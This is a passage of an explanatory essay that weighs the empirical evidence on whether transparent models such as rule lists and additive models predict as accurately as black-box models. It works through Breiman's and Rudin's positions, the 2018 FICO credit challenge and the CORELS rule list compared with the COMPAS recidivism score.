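# Do transparent models predict as accurately as black boxes? The empirical evidence

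## What is being compared, and what counts as equal accuracy?

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's debts and payment history, to make a forecast, such as the chance that the applicant will default. In a transparent model, a person can follow the whole computation from the named inputs to the prediction. Outsiders can't do this with a black box, either because the function is too complicated for a human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) draws this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A secret model may be quite simple, and secrecy by itself doesn't improve forecasts, so the dispute over accuracy is about complicated models.

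Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that on many problems black boxes predict little or no better than transparent models. The older view, which she calls widespread, is that making a model transparent reduces its accuracy. The disagreement matters for policy because Rudin has suggested a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent model performs equally well. How often this rule would apply depends on how well transparent models predict and on what "equally well" means.

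### The two positions

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the older view its best-known form in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), writing that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave random forests, which pool the votes of many trees, A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, because he thought it hopeless to untangle a vote of 100 trees. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and advised going for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

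He supported the grades with data from ten datasets, comparing the test error of a forest with that of a single tree. For recognising letters of the alphabet, the error fell from 12.4% with the tree to 3.4% with the forest. For diabetes, it barely fell, from 25.3% to 24.2%.

Fifteen years later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, built a programme on the same idea. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), gave would-be applicants a presentation, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It included a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis, explainability on the other and the names of the main techniques scattered between them. Gunning used the chart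 again in a later programme update, and Gunning and Aha reprinted it in a 2019 magazine article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

Rudin objects that this chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could draw it fairly, and questions whether comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would show that interpretable models are less accurate. Gunning had labelled the explainability axis "notional", so he wasn't presenting the chart as a measurement. Rudin's objection means the chart isn't evidence for a trade-off, but it doesn't show that no trade-off exists.

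Her own claim has several qualifiers that are easy to miss. She calls it a myth that a trade-off *necessarily* exists. She writes that for structured data with meaningful features, there is *often* no significant difference between complex classifiers (deep networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, rule lists) *after preprocessing*, which means after someone has turned the raw records into sensible columns.

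She adds a second claim. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and then repairing the data brought significant improvements. If that holds generally, transparency raises accuracy over the life of a project. Benchmarks on fixed datasets can't test this, so nearly all the published comparisons apply only to the first claim.

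In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) now claims that simple models can match black boxes on most tabular problems (data in rows and columns, each column a named measurement) where the outcome is noisy, meaning that two cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. For example, one borrower may repay a loan while another with the same file defaults, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She grants that neural networks dominate vision and language. She argues that many different models predict about equally well on noisy data, and that some of them are likely to be simple.

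Taken literally, the two positions barely contradict each other, because Breiman wrote "generally" and "usually", and Rudin writes "often" and "most". The remaining disagreement is about the share of problems on which the transparent model is less accurate, by how much, and which transparent model is used.

### The models, from point scores to neural networks

Take an invented applicant who uses 80% of her credit limit, missed one payment last year and has four years of credit history.

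A **scoring system** adds up small whole-number points for a few conditions. It might give two points for using more than 75% of the limit, one for a missed payment and one for a history under five years. She scores 4, which a printed table converts to a risk. Rudin reproduces a real scoring system for re-arrest within three years of release. It has five conditions, each worth plus or minus one point, and its totals run from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (95.3%).

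A **rule list** is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. For example, a list might predict default for anyone with two or more missed payments, then for anyone who has used more than 75% of their credit limit and has under five years of credit history, and predict repayment for everyone else. The second rule is the first that applies to her, so the list predicts default.

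A **small decision tree** is more flexible, because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. How the tree came about matters here. The classic 1984 algorithm, CART, picks splits by rules of thumb and then prunes. Newer algorithms search for the tree or rule list that minimises the training error plus a charge for size:

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

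With $\lambda = 0.01$, the search trades one percentage point of training accuracy for one fewer condition. Breiman's B for prediction was a grade for CART, and Rudin objects that he applied it to all decision trees.

**Linear regression** multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number. **Logistic regression** also converts that sum into a probability. In both, a rise in credit use from 10% to 20% of the limit changes the sum as much as a rise from 80% to 90%, because each input has a fixed weight.

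An **additive model** drops that restriction. It has one curve per input, sometimes with a few terms that combine two inputs, and adds up the heights of the curves. Rudin gives the example of using age to predict re-arrest. The risk ought to fall with age and then level off, which a curve can represent but a straight line can't.

The black boxes in these comparisons are mostly of three kinds. A **random forest** grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a slightly altered copy of the training data and with some randomness in the choice of splits, and returns the class that most trees pick. **Gradient boosting** adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. A **neural network** passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, so even the first layer combines inputs such as debts and missed payments into quantities that have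 no name.

### One applicant, two computations

Suppose a logistic regression has learned the weights below. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

$$-2.0 + 0.02 \times 80 + 0.6 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = -0.2$$

The conversion $1/(1+e^{0.2})$ gives a 45% chance of default. Anyone with the weights can see that the missed payment added 0.6 to her score, as it would for every applicant. Without it, her risk would be 31%.

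A boosted ensemble of 300 trees starts from the average applicant, say at log-odds of −1.4 (a risk of about 20%), and corrects from there:

- Tree 1: more than 70% of the limit used, and a missed payment. Add 0.5.
- Tree 2: under five years of history, and more than 50% of the limit used. Add 0.3.
- Tree 3: a missed payment, but more than two years of history. Add 0.1.

That makes −0.5, or 38%. If the other 297 trees add a net 0.2, the total is −0.3 and the forecast is 43%.

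The two forecasts nearly agree, and each single tree is as easy to read as a rule. But the effect of the missed payment now depends on how much credit she uses and how long she has had it, by amounts spread over hundreds of trees, and the practical way to find it is to run the whole ensemble again without the missed payment. (If every tree could use only one input, the sum would collapse into one curve per input. An explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, gets its curves in roughly this way.)

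The term "transparent" applies to models of very different complexity, from a three-line rule to an additive model with fifty curves. A patient reader could follow those curves one at a time but could hardly keep them all in mind at once. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items, give or take two. In her 2025 paper, she counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper, and she includes additive models. She also writes that there is "a world of difference in predictive power" between a linear model and an additive one.

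A result for one kind of transparent model is not evidence about another kind, whether it favors transparent models or black boxes. A tie between an additive model and gradient boosting is no evidence for rule lists, nor do we learn anything about additive models from Breiman's random forests beating CART trees.

### Five terms for measuring accuracy

**Accuracy** is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. A model that is right about 80 applicants in 100 has an accuracy of 0.80, but if 80 in 100 repay, predicting repayment for everybody also scores 0.80. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. At 50%, both models above classify the applicant as a likely repayer, but at 44% they classify her differently.

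**AUC** does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a defaulter) above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two defaulters have forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3, and three repayers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A tied pair counts as half, which matters for a point score with only six possible totals because many people get the same forecast.

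**Log loss** scores the predicted probabilities themselves. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. When someone defaults, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave default a probability of 0.9, 0.51 if it gave 0.6, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. A few confident mistakes can therefore give a model a poor log loss even when its accuracy is good.

**Calibration** is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 200 applicants with a forecast default risk of 20%, about 40 should default; if 60 do, the model understates the risk. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants. If every forecast of a well-calibrated model were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a lender who set interest rates by the halved forecasts would lose money.

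Two models can be equal on one measure and unequal on another, so a claim of equal accuracy means little unless it specifies the measure.

**Cross-validation** estimates any of these figures without testing a model on cases it was trained on. For example, a researcher might split 1,000 applicants into five groups of 200, train a model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. If the five accuracies are 0.71, 0.75, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73, the estimate is their mean, 0.73. Breiman used a similar method on his smaller datasets, holding out a random tenth of the data, training the tree and the forest on the rest, and averaging the errors over 100 repetitions.

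### How far chance moves one accuracy figure

Suppose a model classifies 730 of 1,000 test cases correctly. Another 1,000 cases from the same source would give a slightly different count. The standard error, which is the typical size of that wobble, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches about twice as far (1.96 times, to be exact), 2.8 points either side, so the data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 76%. Precision is expensive, because halving the interval takes four times as many cases. Getting it down to one point either side would take about 7,600.

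The same arithmetic applies to Breiman's results in the table that supports the Occam dilemma. His diabetes data held 768 people, so the standard error of either error rate is about 1.6 points. The gap between forest and tree is only 1.1 points and could easily be noise. Repeating the split 100 times averages out the variation between splits, but not the uncertainty from having only 768 people. The letters data had a separate test set of 5,000, where the standard error of the tree's error rate is about half a point, so the 9-point gap is very unlikely to be noise.

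Small tests are just as unreliable for showing that two models are equally accurate. On 1,000 cases, a transparent model that is really two percentage points less accurate could match or beat a black box by luck. A lender using it on 100,000 applications a year would then make 2,000 more wrong decisions. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't establish accuracy parity, which requires the difference to be smaller than a margin the researchers stated in advance. When both models are tested on the same cases, much of the chance variation affects both, so a paired test, which looks only at the cases where they disagree, can detect smaller gaps than the interval around a single model's accuracy can.

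## What did the 2018 FICO challenge show?

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score most large US lenders use, released data on home loans and invited researchers to predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments. Rudin's team at Duke entered a transparent model and reported that it predicted as well as any black box they tried. They concluded that nobody needed a black box for these data.

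### The task, the judging and the prizes

The loans were home equity lines of credit, which work like a credit card secured on the borrower's share of a house. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the file covers 10,459 people who received such a line between March 2000 and March 2002. It lists 23 features for each person from credit-bureau records, such as the age of the oldest account or card balances as a percentage of limits. FICO labelled borrowers "bad" if they were at least 90 days late at any point in the 24 months after opening the account. That gives 5,459 bad borrowers and 5,000 good ones. Default is much rarer than this in ordinary lending, and the paper describes the file as resampled.

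FICO's data dictionary also specifies the direction in which 18 of the 23 features should affect predicted risk. For instance, a longer record of on-time payment should never raise the predicted risk. This property is called monotonicity.

Two papers by the Duke team differ on whether the rules demanded a black box. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the team's full account, says the instructions were to create a black box and explain it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) says the guidelines asked for explanations, such as which variables mattered, and "did not necessarily ask for" a model that people could read throughout. The challenge description on OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* page (2023) asks for models with "both high accuracy and explainability",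 which fits the 2018 account better.

The challenge had two rounds of judging. In the organisers' round, as Chen and colleagues describe it, judges saw partial explanations for four borrowers and had to guess what each model had predicted. They couldn't use any team's interactive display or check whether an explanation matched the model behind it. FICO said the score reflected how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who hadn't seen the prediction, and how long they took to go through. FICO then ran its own evaluation, and the Duke team never learned the criteria.

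According to DQINDIA's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge*, Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM Research won the organisers' round and $5,000. A New York University team came second and won $2,000. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that two of its three members were undergraduates on a summer research programme. Duke received $3,000 and a separate FICO Recognition Award for its "fully transparent global model" and its dashboard. These results do not rank the entries by accuracy, although Davis and colleagues later called Duke's entry the best-performing model of the challenge.

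According to Rudin, the prize-giving at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Montreal began with a thought experiment. The audience had to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance of failure. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin objected that the choice left out a robot that could explain itself, and that nobody had said which patients the percentages came from. She is right that the vote has no bearing on accuracy, because it assumed a trade-off and asked only which side people preferred.

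### How Duke's model turns a credit file into a risk

Chen and colleagues call their design a two-layer additive risk model. It first cuts each feature at a few thresholds. To place a cut $\theta$, the program looks for the value that best separates defaulters from repayers, by minimising

$$E(\theta)=\frac{n_1}{n}H(p_1)+\frac{n_2}{n}H(p_2), \qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of borrowers on each side of the cut, $n$ is their total, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who defaulted. $H$ is largest when half the group defaulted and zero when everyone in it had the same outcome. Suppose a cut splits 100 borrowers, half of them defaulters, into two groups of 50, one with 80% defaulters and the other with 20%. This lowers $E$ from 0.69 to 0.50. The program then cuts the resulting groups again in the same way.

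Each threshold gets a weight. For a feature where low values mean high risk, the points are

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{l}\beta_l\,\mathbf{1}[x<\theta_l], \qquad \beta_l\ge 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x<\theta_l]$ is 1 if the value lies below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Every threshold a borrower falls below can only add points, so a lower value never reduces the predicted risk. The constant $\beta_0$ goes to everyone whose value is on record and may be negative. Missing values, which the file stores as −7, −8 or −9 depending on the reason, have weights of their own.

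The most important example is the external risk estimate, a summary of other risk markers that Davis and colleagues liken to a FICO score. Its thresholds are 64, 71, 76 and 81, with weights 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768, and its constant is −1.094. A borrower with an estimate of 33 is below all four:

$$0.782+0.748+0.595+0.768-1.094=1.799$$

A borrower with an estimate of 73 is below only the last two and gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269.

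The points then go into a subscale. The team sorted the 23 features by meaning into ten groups of one to four, such as delinquency or the age of accounts, and each group makes its own small forecast:

$$r^{[k]}=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{group }k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The external risk estimate has a subscale to itself. The Duke display shows a risk of 81.9% for 1.799 points, which implies an intercept $b_k$ of about −0.29. With that intercept, the whole subscale fits in a small table:

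| External risk estimate | Points | Subscale risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 | 82% |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 | 67% |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 | 49% |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |

Finally, the model takes a weighted sum of the ten subscale risks and converts it to a probability:

$$r=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\, r^{[k]}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k\ge 0$$

One demonstration borrower has a predicted default risk of 95.2%. The largest contributions to the sum are 1.973 from delinquency and 1.947 from the age of accounts. A reader can open the delinquency subscale to see what contributed to the 1.973, such as the fact that fewer than 96% of the borrower's accounts had a clean record.

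Training uses ordinary logistic regression with the sign constraints, first for each subscale separately and then for the final sum. The result resembles a small neural network, except that each hidden unit uses only a few related features and outputs a named score.

### The ten-fold comparison

Chen and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to compare their model with logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, boosting and neural networks. They ran each standard method separately on the original features and on the thresholded features their own model uses. XGBoost, in the table below, is a widely used program for gradient boosting. The single-layer model is the Duke design without the subscales.

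| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, thresholded | AUC, original features | AUC, thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive | – | 0.738 | – | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive | – | 0.736 | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.699 | 0.731 | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network (two layers, sigmoid) | 0.684 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
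| CART tree | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.679 | 0.697 | 0.744 | 0.757 |

Duke's model has the best figure in both thresholded columns, but it leads XGBoost by only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about 60 borrowers in 10,000. A paired test across the ten folds found CART, random forest, one version of boosted trees and some of the neural networks significantly worse than Duke's model, but not XGBoost. Nobody had stated a margin for equality in advance, and the paper doesn't report the spread of the paired differences, so readers can't work out how much less accurate than XGBoost Duke's transparent model could still be, despite its measured lead.

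Thresholding the features made more difference than the choice among the leading methods. It raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points, logistic regression's by 3.2 and the neural network's by 4.7. Every method gained in both accuracy and AUC. The team says average precision also rose for every method, but its table shows slight drops for two of the deeper networks. XGBoost's accuracy on the original features was 0.709, compared with 0.738 for Duke's model, but most of that gap disappears when XGBoost also uses the thresholded features.

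This result partly supports Rudin's view that work on the data matters more than the choice of algorithm. But the preparation here also makes up most of the transparent model. After thresholding, even plain logistic regression can fit a nonlinear response to each feature, and it matches XGBoost.

Rudin has also recalled that, about a week after receiving the data, the team found that methods ranging from deep networks to classical linear models differed by less than 1%. In the thresholded columns, that is true of the better performers, but the range across all methods is about four points.

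### Thresholds and tuning

The program chose the thresholds based on who defaulted. If the team ran it once on the whole file, the test borrowers' outcomes influenced the features later used to test the models. Chen and colleagues write that they chose the thresholds using "training data", but they don't say in the main text or the appendices whether they repeated the procedure inside each fold.

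This would probably matter little for the comparison between Duke's model and XGBoost on thresholded features, since both would have had the same advantage. It could inflate the gain from thresholding the original features, but the effect is likely to be modest because a handful of cuts per feature are unlikely to overfit much to the outcomes of some 10,000 people.

The more serious gap is that the paper reports no tuning of the black boxes, whose settings, such as the number and depth of trees, need to be adjusted to the data. The closest it comes is trying neural networks with two, four or eight layers and two kinds of nonlinearity.

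The random forest's results suggest that this made a difference. In the Duke table, a forest does worse than a single CART tree on both versions of the features, the reverse of what Breiman found on his datasets. Davis and colleagues later got 73.8% from a forest of 140 trees on the same data, against Duke's 69.7%. They prepared the features differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a four-point gap suggests that a forest can do better than Duke's did. XGBoost's score looks much better. Still, the table only compares Duke's model with the versions of the black boxes that the team ran.

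### IBM's rules, and who else entered a transparent model

Rudin has said that, as far as she knew, her team was the only one to enter an interpretable model rather than a black box. IBM's first-prize entry makes this doubtful, because Chen and colleagues themselves describe it as a set of sparse Boolean rules. They claim only that "the vast majority" of entries explained black boxes.

IBM's method learns a rule of the form "predict default if this clause holds, or that one", where each clause joins a few conditions with "and". The number of possible clauses grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the program uses column generation instead of listing them all. It starts with a small pool of clauses and solves an optimisation problem to find the best combination in the pool, with a penalty for every clause and condition. It then uses the solution to search for a new clause that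 would improve the result, adds it to the pool and solves again, until it finds no further improvement.

A tutorial for IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360 runs a simplified version on the FICO data. The complete model it learns is:

- predict default if the external risk estimate is 75 or less and the borrower has 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts;
- predict default if the estimate is 72 or less and the borrower has more than 17 satisfactory accounts;
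- otherwise predict repayment.

A person can apply that without a computer. It was right for 69.7% of held-out borrowers, and the tutorial reports close to 72% for the full version of the method, which uses slightly longer rules. The tutorial documents the method and not the contest entry, so the exact rules that IBM submitted may have differed. But if IBM submitted rules of this kind as its model, Duke's was not the only transparent entry, and the judges gave first prize to a transparent model. That would not be surprising, since the judges in that round had to work out predictions from partial explanations.

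Chen and colleagues objected that rules this short ignore most of a person's credit history, including delinquencies, and give a yes or no where a loan officer wants a probability. In the Duke cross-validation, IBM's rules had an accuracy of 0.711, 2.7 percentage points below Duke's model, and an AUC of only 0.621.

The AUC figure looks wrong, or at least it can't come from plain yes/no predictions. A yes/no rule gives only two possible scores. If tied pairs count as half, its AUC is the simple average of the share of defaulters it flags and the share of repayers it clears. Accuracy averages the same two shares but weights them by class size, and the classes here are nearly equal in size. A rule with an accuracy of 0.711 should therefore have an AUC between about 0.69 and 0.73. (Davis and colleagues tested a single rule and got 70.7% and 70.6%.) Perhaps the Duke team scored the rules another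 way. An AUC of 0.71 would still be far below 0.806, so the complaint about ranking borrowers still holds, but the gap is only about half as large as reported.

The same tutorial fits a model that adds up weighted rules. Each rule it learned has only one condition, so the model amounts to one curve for each of the 14 features it uses, out of 23. Its accuracy is 72.6%, higher than the tutorial's neural network. In both IBM's toolkit and Duke's table, an additive model predicted better than a short yes/no rule.

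### A neural network takes the lead in 2023

Davis and colleagues, one of whom worked at FICO, reanalyzed the data using five-fold cross-validation. They prepared the data differently, replacing each value with its "weight of evidence", a number that reflects the mix of good and bad borrowers among people with similar values. They included Duke's model as a benchmark and estimated standard errors by resampling the data and retraining 1,000 times.

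| Model | Accuracy (standard error) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 74.75% (0.98) | 81.40% |
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 74.12% (0.88) | 81.01% |
| Random forest, 140 trees | 73.77% (0.01) | 79.82% |
| Shallow optimal tree | 72.28% (1.03) | 74.18% |
| Two learned rules | 70.92% (0.94) | 70.62% |
| One learned rule | 70.71% (0.92) | 70.64% |

They conclude that the neural network outperforms Duke's model. The difference is 0.63 points, smaller than the standard error of either figure, so this is weak evidence of a real advantage. Duke's evidence for a 0.6-point lead over XGBoost is about as weak. In each study, the model the researchers favored came first by an amount that chance could easily produce.

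The gap between the network and the shortest rules is larger. The single rule, which predicts default for anyone with an external risk estimate below 72, scores four points below the network. Davis and colleagues argue that even a few points matter in a market this size, and they are surely right. But Duke's model is readable and recovers 3.4 of those points, so a lender with these data who wanted both accuracy and transparency would lose little by choosing it.

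### What one noisy dataset can establish

The FICO data are a good counterexample to the claim that a transparent model must always lose appreciable accuracy, because two teams with different preferences both found an additive model within a point of the best black box. But we can't tell from one example how common such cases are. Chen and colleagues make their wider claim about credit scoring conditional on the FICO file being "at all representative", and they say it is unclear whether other financial applications need black boxes.

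These data may have been especially well suited to simple models. The features are already summaries of a person's credit history, and one of them resembles a credit score. A single cutoff on that score classifies 70.7% of borrowers correctly, and the best reported model reaches 74.75%, so more complex methods have added at most about four percentage points. Much of the remaining error may be noise that no model can remove.

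The sample also differs from the population a loan officer sees. It contains only people who received credit, and about half of them defaulted. Accuracy measured at that default rate wouldn't carry over to ordinary lending, although the AUC depends less on the share of defaulters.

Other credit data give similar results. On a German file of 1,000 loan applicants, Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.807 for their model, 0.804 for the best neural network, 0.801 for logistic regression and 0.798 for XGBoost. With so few applicants, these differences are not meaningful. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and found that transparent models with only ten features performed comparably to XGBoost. The method still used a black box, because the researchers chose the ten features by first explaining an XGBoost model.

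Lenders also care whether a model stays accurate over time, which the FICO comparisons did not measure. Chen and colleagues argue that transparency matters most when the economy shifts and past defaults no longer predict new ones, because a lender can see which parts of the model to adjust. Testing that would require training the models on borrowers from one period and scoring them on borrowers from a later one. Both teams drew their training and test cases from the same two years of applications.

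## Does a three-rule list match COMPAS?

Some US courts use a commercial risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) when they decide on bail or parole. In 2018 a team that included Rudin reported that three if-then rules predicted re-offending in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. A company had built COMPAS years earlier using data on other people, whereas the FICO teams had trained their own black boxes on the loan data.

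### The score and the Broward County data

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns COMPAS and keeps its formula secret. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022) describes its inputs and outputs. Staff ask a defendant 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. The software returns a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of re-offending within two years, and a separate score for violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

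In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It matched them with records of new charges over the following two years and argued that COMPAS was racially biased. Among people with no new charge, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones. Critics disputed this interpretation, but the data let outsiders test a model they couldn't inspect.

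### How CORELS finds the best list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the Broward data to test whether a transparent model could predict as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the lowest $R$, which is the share of training cases it misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule before the final "otherwise". They set $\lambda$ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to reduce the number of misclassified people by at least 31 in a training set of roughly 6,200.

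The team first turned each record into 13 yes/no features, such as "aged 18 to 20", and used these singly or in pairs to make about 122 possible conditions. There are about 25 billion ways to arrange five of those conditions in order. The team estimated that checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and that checking every list of up to ten would take 21 million years.

CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch-and-bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. Once an early rule applies to a person, later rules can't change that person's prediction, so any mistakes the opening rules make are permanent. Every list that starts with those rules must therefore have an $R$ of at least

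$$b=\frac{\text{cases the opening rules misclassify}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of opening rules. Suppose the best complete list so far has an $R$ of 0.350, and some pair of opening rules already misclassifies 34.5% of everyone. Adding the penalty of 0.010 for two rules gives a bound of 0.355, so CORELS can discard that opening and every list that begins with it.

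Other bounds remove more lists from the search. If several orderings of the same conditions cover the same people, CORELS keeps only the most accurate. It also counts the errors that no model can avoid because people with identical records had different outcomes. On the Broward data, it found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to rule out all the others.

The proof covers only the training score, for lists made from those 122 conditions at that value of $\lambda$. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new defendants, and another kind of model might predict better.

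### The rules, applied to one defendant

The team ran ten-fold cross-validation, and in seven of the ten rounds CORELS returned this list or a close variant:

- if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence;
- otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior crimes, predict a new offence;
- otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior crimes, predict a new offence;
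- otherwise, predict none.

In the other three rounds it added a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior crimes.

A hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior crimes is too old for the first rule but meets the second, so the list predicts that he will offend again. At 23, with the same record, he would meet none of the three rules, and the list would predict no new offence.

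Angelino and colleagues also restricted CORELS to age and prior crimes. It then produced the same two rules in every round. They predict a new offence for anyone with more than three prior crimes, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. However, the two-rule and three-rule lists sometimes disagree about individuals. For a 19-year-old man with no record, only the three-rule list predicts a new offence.

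### The ten-fold result

Angelino and colleagues compared the list with COMPAS by treating a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-offending, as ProPublica had done. On 6,907 people with complete records, mean accuracy across the ten folds was 0.665 for CORELS (standard deviation 0.018) and 0.660 for COMPAS (standard deviation 0.019). The gap is 0.5 percentage points, or about 35 people. The standard error of either accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points for a sample this size, so the data don't show which is more accurate.

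The team also ran eight other learning methods, including logistic regression, random forests, CART trees and AdaBoost, an early form of boosting. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. They add that accuracy varied far more between folds than between methods, but this is weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate. With about 690 people in a fold, chance alone moves accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and a fold of unusually hard cases lowers the accuracy of every method. The relevant figure is how much the difference in accuracy between two methods varies from fold to fold.

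There is a bigger problem with using these results against black boxes in general. Seven of the eight methods, including the random forest, ran at default settings, and they received only the 13 yes/no features. A forest can't distinguish 18-year-olds from 20-year-olds if the data put them in one group. The comparison is good evidence that a complicated model gains little accuracy from these 13 features, but it doesn't show how accurately a tuned forest would predict from a full criminal history.

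### What a tie with COMPAS leaves open

COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, but its model may be simple. According to Räz, its developers describe the general-risk score as a linear model derived from 2002 data by LASSO regression, which sets many of the weights to zero. If this description is right, an outsider who had the weights could probably follow the computation. In that case, the tie is evidence that the secrecy and the long questionnaire added little accuracy in Broward County, but it isn't evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy.

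CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on people from the same county and years as the people it was tested on. COMPAS was trained on older data, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, note that its developers appear to have built it for people on parole, while Broward County used it before trial.

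Wang and colleagues trained five standard methods in Kentucky and tested them in Broward County. For re-offending of any kind within two years, the AUC was 3.5 to 6.0 points lower than for the same methods trained in Broward. In the other direction, the loss was 5.1 to 8.6 points. We can't simply add these figures to the accuracy of COMPAS, because it is a different model and accuracy is a different measure, but a handicap anywhere near this size would be much larger than a half-point lead.

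Finally, the comparison reduced the COMPAS score to two groups, split at 5, so a defendant with a 5 counted the same as one with a 10. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well COMPAS ranks people within each group, which a judge might care about.

Angelino and colleagues question the value of COMPAS if free rules predict equally well. The question is fair for a county that pays for the score, and the handicaps don't weaken it much, because the county buys COMPAS as it is. But a rule list that matches COMPAS may still predict less accurately than the best black box someone could train.

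### People with no training do about as well

Other work on the Broward data suggests that COMPAS's accuracy is not hard to match. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a logistic regression using only age and prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people online to predict re-offending from short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of adult and juvenile offences. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after each guess whether it was right. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

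Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and extended it to three more datasets, with 645 participants in all. On the original Broward task they got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64% for people who received feedback, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own logistic regression.

People did worse on the other datasets. In one, only 11% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without. But accuracy is not very useful here, because predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime is also right 89% of the time.

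Lin and colleagues found a related problem in two datasets from another risk tool, the LSI-R. When they gave their logistic regression ten more facts about each person, such as employment and substance use, its accuracy barely changed but its AUC improved. The main comparison between CORELS and COMPAS used only accuracy, so it could have missed a difference in AUC.

### Faults in the Broward records

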